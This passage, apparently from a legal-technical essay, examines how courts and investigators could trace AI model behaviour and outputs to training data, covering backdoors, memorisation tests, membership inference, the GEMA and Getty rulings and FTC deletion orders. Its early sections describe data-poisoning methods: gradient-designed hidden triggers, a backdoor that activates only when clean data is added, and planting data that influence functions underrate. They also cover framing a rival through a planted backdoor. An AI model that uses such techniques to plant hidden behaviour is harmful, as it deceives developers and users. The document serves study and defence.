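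This would be hard to do with pages on the open web. The teacher and student normally have to start as the same model. Dubiński and colleagues' student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which an ordinary document doesn't contain. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they changed the system prompt or trained all the student's weights instead of a small added set. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) does report the effect after training all the weights of one model, though it usually faded with further training. A company that supplies machine-written fine-tuning data is a more realistic source than an anonymous web page.

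Such a company might not know about the trait, because someone else could have tampered with the model that wrote its data. The evidence would also be hard to explain to a court. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even a correct trace would leave the relation between the data and the behaviour unclear. An expert could show by retraining that the lists had an effect, but could not point to anything in them that a judge would recognise as the cause. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), researchers have started developing ways to find such lists in otherwise harmless datasets.

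Someone with enough technical skill can also hide an ordinary backdoor. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used gradients to design text that taught a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. The designed text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The researchers suggest that dataset owners could use the technique to protect their data. A newspaper, for example, could hide such text in its archive, then give a developer's model the secret prompt. The secret response would be very strong evidence that the archive was in the training set, but it would not show that the articles had affected anything else the model does.

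### A backdoor that needs innocent data

Clarke and colleagues' main finding is that planted data can be harmless until somebody adds clean data to it. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. The original model, without that instruction, continued lists for other users. They then fine-tuned student models on different combinations of these lists and asked them ordinary questions that mentioned Michael.

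| Fine-tuning data | Answers in German |
|---|---|
| 5,000 planted lists | 0% |
| 30,000 clean lists | 0% |
| 5,000 planted and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

Longer training on the planted lists alone didn't produce the effect. The students also kept answering in English if the prompt mentioned another name or none.

The researchers' explanation is that the planted lists always combine two things, the number task and the name Michael. Training could link German to either, but it is easier to link it to the task, which takes up much more of the text than one name. An ordinary question about Michael contains no number task, so the student answers in English. The clean lists contain the task without any influence towards German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In a simplified model, the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

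L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk))

Here p is the number of planted examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples match the planted ones. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c represents how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger; a is much smaller. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 planted examples give L = 0.03 on their own and L = 0.76 when combined with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and the clean data does not affect L.

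This makes it hard to assign responsibility by causation. Removing the planted lists lowers the rate from 72% to zero, and so does removing the clean ones. If the original model never answers in German either, the Shapley value of each batch is 36 points, half the total. The people who supplied the clean lists did nothing wrong, but by both calculations their lists are as much a cause as the planted ones. A court would also need evidence of what each contributor intended or should have known, which neither calculation provides.

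Shan and colleagues' procedure would have the same difficulty. It discards a group only if the misbehaviour survives without it, which is true of neither group here. If forgetting worked as well as retraining, the procedure would stop at the first split and identify all 105,000 lists as responsible.

A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could also clear it wrongly. Clarke and colleagues showed this with examples of cheating on tasks, all paired with an instruction to cheat. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time when given that instruction, not much above the original model's 4.3%. The rate rose to 15.7% when most of the training data was clean examples with an ordinary instruction.

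These experiments mainly used small language models and fine-tuning, and nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining. The effect is also unusual, since clean data made little difference to Souly and colleagues' backdoors and reduced the false rejections in *Chunky Post-Training*.

### Planting data that influence functions underrate

An attacker who expects an investigator to use influence functions can choose data whose scores will be too low. In the earlier example with four numbers, the influence function underestimated the effect of removing the 10, giving 1.25 instead of 1.67, because it ignored the resulting loss of curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct this for simple models by dividing the ordinary estimate by 1 − h, where h is roughly the example's share of the curvature in the direction it pulls. For the 10, h is a quarter,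 so the corrected estimate is 1.25 / (1 − 0.25) = 1.67.

In a large dataset h is usually tiny, but an attacker can plant an example so unusual that it supplies most of the curvature in its own direction. If h is 0.9, the ordinary estimate is only a tenth of the true effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this kind of attack by adding a wrongly labelled picture, such as a car labelled "truck", to the training data of a simple image classifier. The ordinary method underestimated the effect of removing the picture, while the corrected method's estimate was close to the true effect.

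The correction treats examples separately, so it helps less with a group. Suppose ten identical documents together supply 90% of the curvature in some direction. Each has an h of 0.09, so correcting the scores one by one raises their total by about 10%, but the true effect of removing all ten is ten times the original estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof of accuracy assumes that different examples mostly pull in different directions, but documents planted to teach the same trigger pull in the same direction. Their experiments also used simple classifiers, not language models.

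### From the document to the person

Even a perfect trace identifies only the documents, not who planted them. To find out who planted a web page, an investigator needs the developer's record of where and when it collected the page, the website's record of which account posted it, and evidence of who was using that account.

Any of these may be missing or misleading. A domain can change hands, so the investigator has to know who controlled it when the developer's software visited. Its current owner may have had no involvement. Training data may also pass through several collectors, labellers and brokers. As Shan and colleagues point out, good records might lead to a dishonest supplier, or only to a hacked server. An account's registered holder may not be the person responsible either. In *D'Aloia*, Bitkub had its customer's details, but Farnhill still could not connect her to the fraud on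 D'Aloia.

Timestamps are better for ruling out suspects than for identifying the culprit. A page that went online after the developer had finished collecting data can't have caused the backdoor. The developer's usage logs may be more useful, because an attacker has to use the trigger to exploit the backdoor. Someone who types an obscure trigger phrase into a new model on its first day probably knew what it would do. The logs are less useful for code completion, where the trigger can be code that innocent programmers also write.

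Identification is easier when contributors deal directly with the developer. A company that pays contractors for fine-tuning examples should know who sent which file, although Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to trace a misclassification to the participants who caused it. According to Gao and colleagues, methods of this kind typically require the server to keep information from training, which developers of large models generally don't do.

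Someone might also try to frame an innocent person. The simplest way is to report a made-up misbehaviour that resembles a rival's published code, so that a tool like CodeTracer traces it to the rival. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a human should review reports. The developer should also enter the reported prompt into a stored copy of the model, since a made-up backdoor won't appear.

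A real backdoor planted under a rival's name, for example from the rival's stolen account, is much harder to detect. Technical tests would correctly show that the documents were in the training set, caused the behaviour, and came from the rival's account. Retraining can't distinguish the rival from an impostor, because the text has the same effect whoever posted it. Telling them apart requires evidence about people, such as login records, payments, drafts on a computer, and who knew the trigger before anyone had published it.

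### When the wrongdoer doesn't hold the pool

A person who plants documents deliberately mixes them with everyone else's, but a court can't use the presumption against the mixer to decide who that person was. Resolving the doubt against a suspect because the suspect created it would assume what the developer has to prove. Hallett was the wrongdoer and held the account, and nobody doubted who he was. With planted documents, the developer holds the pool and the records, and the wrongdoer's identity is usually the main thing in dispute.

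The presumption could help once there is independent proof against someone. Suppose investigators prove that a contractor planted 100 documents, and find another 150 with the same secret trigger from accounts they can't trace. The contractor cites Souly and colleagues' results to argue that 100 would not have been enough to create the backdoor. A court could reasonably require the contractor to show that the other 150 came from someone else, since the contractor helped create the uncertainty and is more likely than the developer to know who planted them. That would be much less fair if the trigger had already been public, because anyone could have copied it.

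Someone harmed by the model doesn't have to show which documents caused the fault if their complaint is that the developer released the model without testing it properly. The developer does have to show this if it wants whoever planted the documents to reimburse it.

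## Lyrics and watermarks in model outputs: GEMA v OpenAI and Getty v Stability

Some outputs are easier to trace than a backdoor because they contain something people recognise. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on outputs containing song lyrics and a photo agency's watermark, respectively. Both courts connected the outputs to training data without influence scores or retraining.

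### Nine song lyrics

GEMA, a German collecting society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked OpenAI's chatbot plain questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were or how its chorus went, and it answered without searching the web.

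Its answers mixed real lyrics with invented ones. For "36 Grad", it gave the 25-word chorus word for word and then made up a first verse. For "Männer", it got four lines right, 15 words in all, and added others that Grönemeyer never wrote. It reproduced much larger parts of five of the songs.

OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked these answers, partly by telling customised versions of the chatbot that they were experts who knew every lyric. To show what a determined user can make the chatbot produce, OpenAI gave it a riddle with thirteen clues. One clue asked for six times six, and another for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, Neuer, which is also a German word for "new". The combined answers formed lines from two of the songs.

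The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA because the riddle's clues determine every word of the result, whereas a question that mentions only a song's title leaves the model to supply the rest. They also ruled out chance, because the lyrics were too long and complex.

In German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with a device. OpenAI argued that its model holds only what it learned from all its training data about how words go together. The judges held that a copy doesn't have to be a separate block of data. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. They did not decide how memorisation works, because a simple prompt could retrieve the lyrics in recognisable form. GEMA therefore didn't have to show which weights held which lyric.

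The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because it had chosen and prepared the data and designed and trained the models, and the lawyers' questions had not dictated the content. OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages, the amount of which is still to be settled. German law lets developers copy works to analyse them automatically, but the judges held that this exception doesn't cover copies that remain in the finished model. Förster (2026) notes that the copies OpenAI made while assembling its training data were not in dispute.

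Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. In a later case, decided in July 2026, the regional court ordered the music generator Suno to stop copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth, even for training in the United States (LG München I, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges again found copies in the model. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot.

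### A model without copies

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, saying that Stability had trained its Stable Diffusion text-to-image models partly on Getty's photographs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because, by the trial, it had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. This left secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) sets out Getty's argument that the model was such a copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright.

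*High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible. A set of downloadable weights can therefore be an article. But she dismissed the claim because, in the words of the law firm CMS, Stable Diffusion "did not embody any infringing copies". On this reasoning, a developer can train a model abroad on a photographer's entire work and then bring the model into England, as long as it doesn't contain the pictures.

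The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of *Getty*. The two courts may well disagree about what counts as a copy, but they also had different evidence. The Munich judges saw pages of recognisable lyrics in the outputs and inferred that the model contained them. If Getty had shown that a simple prompt reliably reproduced one of its photographs, Smith would have faced a much harder question.

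The High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she described the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model as a new point on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. Even if Getty wins, the decision won't settle whether training a model in England infringes copyright, because Getty withdrew that part of its case.

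### The watermark

Getty did better with its trade marks. It prints a watermark across preview pictures on its websites, and some versions of Stable Diffusion produced new images with a garbled or legible copy of it. According to the lawyer Sookman's summary of the evidence, real users had generated such images, though some watermarks appeared only when testers wrote prompts designed to produce them, and others were too blurred to matter. Later filtering prevented many watermarks from appearing at all.

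The expert witnesses for both sides agreed that the model produced watermarks because Stability had trained it on "some number of images containing this visible watermark". Smith held Stability responsible because it had trained the model and could have filtered those images out. She found it hard to see how users had any control over when a watermark appeared. Consumers might also think that Getty had licensed the training. According to CMS, Getty won only on isolated past examples of its iStock mark and, for version 2.1, its Getty Images mark.

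Smith could reach "no determination as to the statistical probability" of a watermark in any given situation. She didn't need to, because the experts had settled why the model could produce watermarks and Getty had examples of them. A contributor who can explain a particular output in this way doesn't have to show how common such outputs are, although a court would want to know before assessing damages.

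Sookman calls the finding on responsibility "complex and controversial". Courts have not always held operators of automated services liable for a harm just because they could have prevented it and it wouldn't have occurred without them. His objection concerns whether the developer or the user should be held responsible for an output. It doesn't challenge the causal evidence, which is as good as any a contributor is likely to get.

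The watermark is evidence about a group of pictures, though. The experts didn't say which images the model had learned it from, and removing any one of them would probably have changed nothing. A photographer who sells through Getty couldn't use the watermark to show that her own pictures were in the training set. A watermark on a generated picture of a politician also doesn't show that the model learned to draw him from Getty's photographs. He might have looked the same if Stability had removed every picture with a watermark and trained on other agencies' photographs.

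### Measuring memorisation

GEMA's lawyers tested for memorisation by asking questions and reading the answers. A more exact method uses the probability that the model assigns to each next token. The tester gives the model the beginning of a passage and calculates the probability that it will continue word for word. If the next n tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability of the whole continuation is

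P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each probability assumes that the model has produced all the earlier tokens correctly. Small differences in the probability per token lead to very large differences over a long passage. If every token has the same probability, the probabilities of producing a whole 50-token passage are as follows.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 61% |
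| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | about one in a million billion |

A user would need about 200 attempts on average to see the passage in the second row, so a few failed attempts don't show that the model hasn't retained it. The calculation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model producing the text by chance.

Cooper and colleagues applied this measure to whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta lets anyone download, had at least an even chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. An earlier Meta model of similar size reached 4.4% on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.13% on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

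Most novelists' position is closer to Kadrey's. The Munich judges noted that researchers suspect repetition is a main cause of memorisation, and the web contains far more copies of a famous book than of an ordinary one. A contributor's best evidence therefore depends partly on how often other people have copied the work.

A high probability is also meaningless for text that anyone could predict. A model will continue a list of the months correctly whether or not it has seen a particular calendar. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* that the usual measures of memorisation also pick up what a model has learned in general. They add that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so the right prompt can make it produce anything. OpenAI's riddle showed essentially this. A convincing test needs a long, unusual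 passage and a prompt that reveals little of it.

Word-for-word reproduction of such a passage is the strongest evidence a contributor can have. If a model that had never seen the passage guessed each token correctly one time in ten, it would get all 50 right once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. The tester can practically rule out chance, so the words must have been in the training data and must still be retrievable from the model. They also caused this output, in the sense that a model trained without any copy of the passage would almost certainly not have produced it. An influence score supports these conclusions less directly.

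### Copies on other people's pages

The lyrics are the closest thing in a model to an asset that a claimant can follow, that is, one that remains recognisably the same. But GEMA followed a text that existed in many places, not a single object like a stolen painting. OpenAI said it had got each of the nine lyrics from a web page that hadn't blocked its collection software. If 200 websites had posted the same lyric, the output would look the same whichever one OpenAI had used.

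This matters little in a copyright claim, because copying a copy still reproduces the work, but it matters more when the claim depends on where the developer got the text. Suppose a newspaper gives a developer its archive for a search tool, on condition that nobody trains a model on it. If the model later outputs an article, the developer can say that it got the article from another site that had republished it. A novelist faces the same problem when a review quotes the novel, and would do better to test passages that reviewers are unlikely to quote.

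Errors can sometimes identify the source. If the newspaper's archive contains a misprint that no other version has, and the model repeats it, the archive is the likely origin. But a model tends to reproduce the most common version of a text, so it may output the correct wording even if it trained on the archive.

Someone with access to the training data can search it for an output's exact words. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's own OLMo models. It highlights stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. A long, unusual match is good evidence that the model learned the passage from one or more of those documents. A short phrase such as "it was a dark night" may match thousands of documents, any of which could be irrelevant. The tool measures overlap, so showing that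 removing a document changes the answer would still require a retraining test.

OLMoTrace would also miss influence like that of the scene with Hal, because the AI assistant didn't quote the scene and there would be no long match to highlight. An expert who reported only exact matches would systematically favour contributors whose words the model repeats over those whose ideas or style it has learned.

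### When the model reproduces nothing

Contributors whose work never appears in a model's output can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular text was in the training set. The simplest version measures the model's loss, or prediction error, on the text, which tends to be lower if the model was trained on it. A variant called MinK% uses only the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities, for example the bottom 20%. Any good model can predict most of an ordinary sentence, but it should assign a low probability to an odd name or turn of phrase unless it was trained on the text.

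Wei and colleagues measured how much training on a document really changes such scores. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, called the Pile. The Pile's creators had randomly put some documents in the training set and held others back for testing. Only chance separates the two groups, so a consistent difference between their scores should be an effect of training. For each of the Pile's 22 parts, the researchers compared up to 1,000 documents from each group using

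Y = α + βD + error

Here Y is a document's memorisation score, and D is 1 if the document was in the training set and 0 if it wasn't. α is the average score of the documents outside the set. β is the average effect that being in the set has on a document's score.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, β was small for every part of the Pile, even those that the Pile's creators had weighted more heavily, such as Wikipedia, which could appear up to three times in the model's training. The difference between kinds of text was much larger. The researchers got a similar result when they tested whether the model could predict the next ten tokens of a document from the previous 40.

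They conclude that a few extra copies do little to make a model memorise a document. The *New York Times*, for example, alleges that OpenAI gave its articles extra weight in training, which could be true without the model having memorised them. The result is worse for membership inference, because any test based on scores will make many mistakes if documents inside and outside the training set have almost the same average score and scores vary widely within both groups.

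The experiment may understate the effect of training. The Pile contains many similar documents, so the model may have trained on text similar to a held-out document. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks one of the assumptions of a randomised trial, though they expect a single document's influence on others to be small. An average can also hide a few documents that the model has memorised.

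How often a positive result is wrong depends on how many of the people tested had work in the training set. Suppose a test correctly flags 15% of the novelists whose books were in the set and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 500 out of 1,000 novelists had books in the set, the test flags 75 correctly and 50 wrongly. If only 100 did, it flags 15 correctly and 90 wrongly, so most of its positive results are false.

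Testing many passages from the same book helps because random errors tend to cancel out. But the novelist also needs comparable text that the model wasn't trained on, and she rarely has it. If she uses chapters she wrote after the developer collected its data, the model may assign them lower probability simply because they mention newer things. Wei and colleagues had a fair comparison only because the Pile's creators had held documents back at random, and they recommend that all developers do this.

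A novelist can create a random comparison before the developer collects her work. She writes 1,000 different strings of meaningless characters, picks one at random, and puts it on every page of her website. After the developer releases the model, she measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the developer didn't use her site, the published string has a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. This error rate follows from the random choice, so no expert has to estimate it.

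The novelist has to plan for this in advance, and a developer that removes repeated or meaningless text will probably remove the marker too. The Pythia results suggest that a marker needs to appear many more than three times to have much effect. The novelist also needs access to the model's probabilities. Even a clear result proves only that the marked text was in the training data, as with the hidden prompts that Bouaziz and colleagues suggested for dataset owners.

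### Getting the answer from the developer

The developer usually knows what was in its training set, so a contributor may be better off demanding the records than testing the model. GEMA didn't have to prove that the lyrics were in the training data because OpenAI accepted that they were. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, an American judge let artists proceed with a copyright claim after one of them pointed to results from a public website that searches training data for images. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) cite the case in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* as an example of what such a search can do at an early stage. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though the summary might not mention an individual novel.

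Wei and colleagues want courts to go further and adopt a standard of "fair learning", which a developer would meet if its training choices did not substantially increase the memorisation of copyrighted work. A claimant would first have to show that she owned the work and that the developer had copied it in training. The developer would then have to show that its choices did not contribute substantially to memorisation. Otherwise, the court could presume that they did. If the developer produced a reasonable analysis, the claimant would have to show that it was flawed.

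This is close to the modest use of the presumption in *Hallett*, which puts the burden of proof on the party that mixed the data and has the records. It would also encourage developers to run tests before anyone sues. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta ran extra experiments, leaving out some data, to justify its choice of training data. But the proposal measures memorisation, so a developer could pass even if its model had learned a novelist's style from her books.

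### Estimating the effect of a whole dataset

Lawsuits often concern a large body of work rather than one document. The random split doesn't work here, because nobody trained a second Pythia without, for example, all the books in the Pile. Wei and colleagues tried an estimate that takes less computation, based on how similar the datasets are.

They took snippets of 50 tokens and used a keyword search to count similar snippets, or neighbours, across a 4.4% sample of the Pile. Text with more neighbours tended to have a lower loss. They fitted a line to the averages for the 22 datasets and used it to predict what would happen if one dataset and its snippets disappeared. If N is the average number of neighbours and N′ is the number left after the removal, the predicted rise in loss is

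b × ln(N / N′)

where b is how steeply loss falls as neighbours increase. If a tenth of a dataset's neighbours come from within it, removing the dataset gives a rise of 0.11b. If nine tenths do, the rise is 2.3b, more than 20 times as large.

For most datasets, including the pirated book collection Books3, the predicted rise was small because most of the neighbours were in other datasets. It was larger for FreeLaw, a collection of American legal texts, and PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers. Each collection's neighbours mostly come from within that collection, so other text is a poor substitute.

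This result wouldn't support a developer's argument that Books3 made little difference to its model. The researchers describe the analysis as correlational, and a line through 22 points can't separate the effect of neighbours from other differences between legal texts, web pages and novels. The number of neighbours also poorly predicted word-for-word memorisation, which is what a novelist would most want to prove. Two sentences can share enough words to count as neighbours without either revealing anything about the plot or style of the other's source. The researchers recommend using such estimates to decide which retraining tests are worth running.

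### Models trained on other models' outputs

All this evidence becomes harder to find when a developer trains a model on another model's output. Suppose the first model trains on the novelist's books, and its developer filters out any answers that quote them. A second model trains on the remaining answers, and a third trains on the second model's answers. The third may have learned something from her books even though its developer never had a copy. A search of its training data for her sentences would find nothing, and any resemblance in its output could look like coincidence.

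Mukherjee and Chang call this "copyright laundering". American copyright law normally requires a claimant to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. They argue that a long chain of models defeats both requirements. The novelist would have to prove what was in the first model's training set, then show that it survived each later round of training.

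Their remedy borrows from the "fruit of the poisonous tree", the American rule that keeps evidence out of a criminal trial if the police found it through an unlawful search. The novelist would first need a ruling that the first model's training infringed copyright, because the developer either obtained the works unlawfully or made use of them that wasn't fair. Courts would then presume that any model "principally derived" from the first model's outputs or weights was tainted too. A later developer could rebut the presumption by proving that its data had an independent and lawful source, rebuilding the model, or verifiably removing the tainted material. Otherwise it could be liable for selling the model even if no output resembled the novelist's work.

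Part of the proposal's appeal is that it resembles tracing, since it follows a chain of derivation from one asset to the next and would have the party with the records explain it. It would also address a gap in the evidence. Cloud and colleagues passed a behaviour from one model to another through lists of numbers, which shows that a filtered dataset can still carry something from the model that generated it, at least when the two models start out the same.

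But "principally derived" is hard to apply over several generations of models. Suppose half of the second model's training text comes from the first model, and half of the third's comes from the second. If a court looks at each step separately, the third model may be tainted because half its text came from a tainted model. If the court traces the text back to the first model, it finds only a quarter, by this crude measure. Mukherjee and Chang would also consider whether the earlier model supplied an important ability, so a small amount of text might be enough. That is sensible, but it requires proving where the ability came from, which is the causation problem the presumption was supposed to avoid.

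The presumption also concerns the whole line of models and doesn't establish whether this novelist's books contributed anything to the latest one. It might justify an order against the later developer, but it doesn't help divide the model among all the authors who could rely on the same ruling. Mark Lemley, an American law professor whom Mukherjee and Chang cite, warned in 2017 that such a strict rule could punish valuable later products that don't themselves infringe.

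## Remedies that do not measure contribution: FTC deletion orders and the Bartz settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, already uses a rule about as strict as the one Mukherjee and Chang propose. When a company trains a model on unlawfully obtained data, the FTC may order it to destroy both the model and the data. Lawyers call this model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. The agency must link the data to the model, but it need not measure how much the data contributed. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* also avoided measuring contribution, by paying the same amount for every book.

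### "In whole or in part"

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the remedy to a 2019 FTC order against Cambridge Analytica. The FTC accused the company of collecting personal information from Facebook users after falsely saying that it would not identify them. Cambridge Analytica used the information to train algorithms that targeted political and commercial advertisements. The FTC ordered the company to delete the information, along with any algorithm or other product that "originated, in whole or in part" from it.

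This was a change of policy. In the same year, the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without parental consent, but let it keep its algorithms. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner, dissented because the fine would not take away the value the data had added to YouTube's prediction algorithm. Later orders mostly followed the Cambridge Analytica wording.

| Company and year | Data | Order about models |
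|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photographs that users had stored in its app | Delete any model developed from them in whole or in part |
| WW International (Weight Watchers), 2022 | Children's information from a weight-loss app | Much the same |
| Ring, 2023 | Customers' video recordings | Delete, unless technically infeasible |
| Amazon, 2023 | Children's voice recordings from Alexa | Keep existing models, but don't use deleted recordings to improve models in future |
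| Rite Aid, 2024 | Photographs and videos of customers | Delete any model derived from them in whole or in part |

The FTC issued similar orders against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025. When Wilf-Townsend's article appeared later that year, no court had ruled on when deletion is appropriate. The FTC settles almost all its privacy cases, so no company had challenged its power to issue these orders.

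That power is open to argument. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the statute the FTC relied on for court orders did not let it recover past profits. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion is still allowed because it involves no money and only prevents future use of the model. Margot Kaminski, reviewing his article for the online law journal Jotwell, suggests the commissioners may have been building a replacement for the remedies they had lost. This could explain why the FTC used deletion more often after 2021, but not why it started in 2019.

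Private claimants have begun to ask for deletion too. The *New York Times* wants a court to order the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its articles. The American Copyright Act allows but does not require courts to order the destruction of items "by means of which" someone could reproduce infringing copies, so evidence of memorisation would help the newspaper's case. Judges first consider whether money would be enough, how much hardship the order would cause each side, and what is best for the public.

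### A blog post of 500 words

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's formula a "no bad bytes" rule, because the whole model must be deleted if any fraction of its training data is unlawful. Under this rule, a single 500-word blog post could force OpenAI to delete its most valuable models. He calculates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train GPT-4. Without them, the model might be worse at discussing Shakespeare, but it would write software and translate documents about as well as before.

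Traditional disgorgement is narrower, because the wrongdoer gives up only the net profit attributable to the wrong. The claimant must offer evidence for a reasonable estimate of that profit, and a court won't award profits that are too remotely connected to the wrong. A deletion order requires the company to delete the entire model without any such inquiry. Wilf-Townsend accepts that this probably did no injustice to Cambridge Analytica or Everalbum, whose specialised models seem to have got most of their value from the unlawful data.

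Deleting a model is as harsh as the rule in *Lupton v White*, but that rule gave the mixture to the victim, while deletion leaves nobody with the model.

A private claimant who won a deletion order could accept money not to enforce it. Wilf-Townsend thinks this is fair if most of the model's value came from the claimant's data. If the claimant contributed only a blog post, the order would let them demand a large payment for data that made no noticeable difference. A public agency can't easily bargain like this, so it may destroy a model worth far more than the harm the model does.

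He proposes that a court should first roughly estimate the model's value and how much of it came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be appropriate. If not, the court could still order deletion after considering how much the developer was to blame, what harm the model would continue to cause, and how deletion would burden the developer and the public. It should also check whether a lesser order would be enough, such as filtering the model's outputs or removing the data's influence from the model.

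He bases the balance of hardship on disputes over buildings that cross a boundary. American judges usually let the builder pay for the strip of land if the intrusion is small, demolition would be expensive and he didn't know about the mistake. Someone who knowingly used unlawful data would be in a weaker position, much like the wrongful improver who made whiskey from another person's corn.

Kaminski objects that valuing the data would bring back the difficulty that made deletion attractive. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate is often enough. One can tell without an exact figure that John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* isn't responsible for much of GPT-4's value.

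That is convincing for one novel in a general-purpose model, but the amount of data is an unreliable guide to its effect. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 planted documents to create a backdoor. Fine-tuned models are also a hard case, as Wilf-Townsend acknowledges. If a general model can be sold as a medical assistant only after training on a hospital's records, taking away either the records or the general model would remove nearly all the product's value. Lord Justice Bridge faced the same problem with the resin and the wood chips in *Borden*.

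### One part in a thousand

Suppose 0.1% of a model's training data is unlawful and all of it came from one supplier. The model cost £100 million to train and is worth £10 billion. The supplier's data might be ordinary web text that many other documents could replace, or it might be the only source of an ability, such as reading a rare kind of medical scan, that accounts for 5% of the model's value.

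| Rule | If the data is easy to replace | If it is the only source of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| "In whole or in part" | Delete the model | Delete the model |
| Proportionate sharing by volume | £10 million | £10 million |
| Causation | About £0 | £500 million |

Only the causal test distinguishes the two kinds of data, but it is also the only one that requires retraining the model or estimating the result of doing so. The effect of the replaceable text might also be too small to tell apart from chance.

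The deletion order need not cost the developer £10 billion, because the developer can train a new model on the other 99.9% of the data. If retraining takes four months and costs £100 million, and the developer loses £50 million of income in each month, the order costs it £300 million. This is much less than the value of the model, but still 30 times the proportionate share. A developer who couldn't afford to retrain would lose the model's full value. The size of the penalty therefore depends largely on the developer's finances and the price of computing power, which have nothing to do with the supplier's data.

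A causation test can also let a developer pay too little. Suppose the developer took all its data unlawfully from 1,000 suppliers, each providing 0.1%, and the rest of the data can easily make up for the loss of any one supplier's. Testing the suppliers one at a time gives about £0 for each, although removing all of them would leave no model. Proportionate sharing gives each £10 million, which adds up to the full £10 billion.

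A court could avoid this by testing the effect of all the unlawful data together. Wilf-Townsend similarly recommends group lawsuits, because one person's interest in a few online posts will rarely outweigh the cost of a large model, but the combined interests of everyone in the same position might.

### Deletion as a deterrent

Deletion makes more sense as a deterrent than as a way of returning a gain. A company that collects data unlawfully usually wants to build something with it, so if it has to delete only the data, it keeps most of what it wanted and can use its existing models to help train new ones. The old model may also keep revealing or inferring private information about people. Rebecca Slaughter, another FTC commissioner, wrote that companies considering unlawful collection should learn from the orders that it was "Not worth it".

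A large enough fine could deter them too, but it is hard to calculate. If a developer gains g from unlawful data and has a probability q of being caught, the penalty P removes the expected profit only if

q × P ≥ g, or P ≥ g / q

For a gain of £10 million and a one in ten chance of being caught, P must be at least £100 million. The £300 million cost of retraining in the example would be about right if the chance were one in 30, which is plausible because outsiders rarely see training data. Courts also struggle to value a loss of privacy in money, and a deletion order doesn't require them to.

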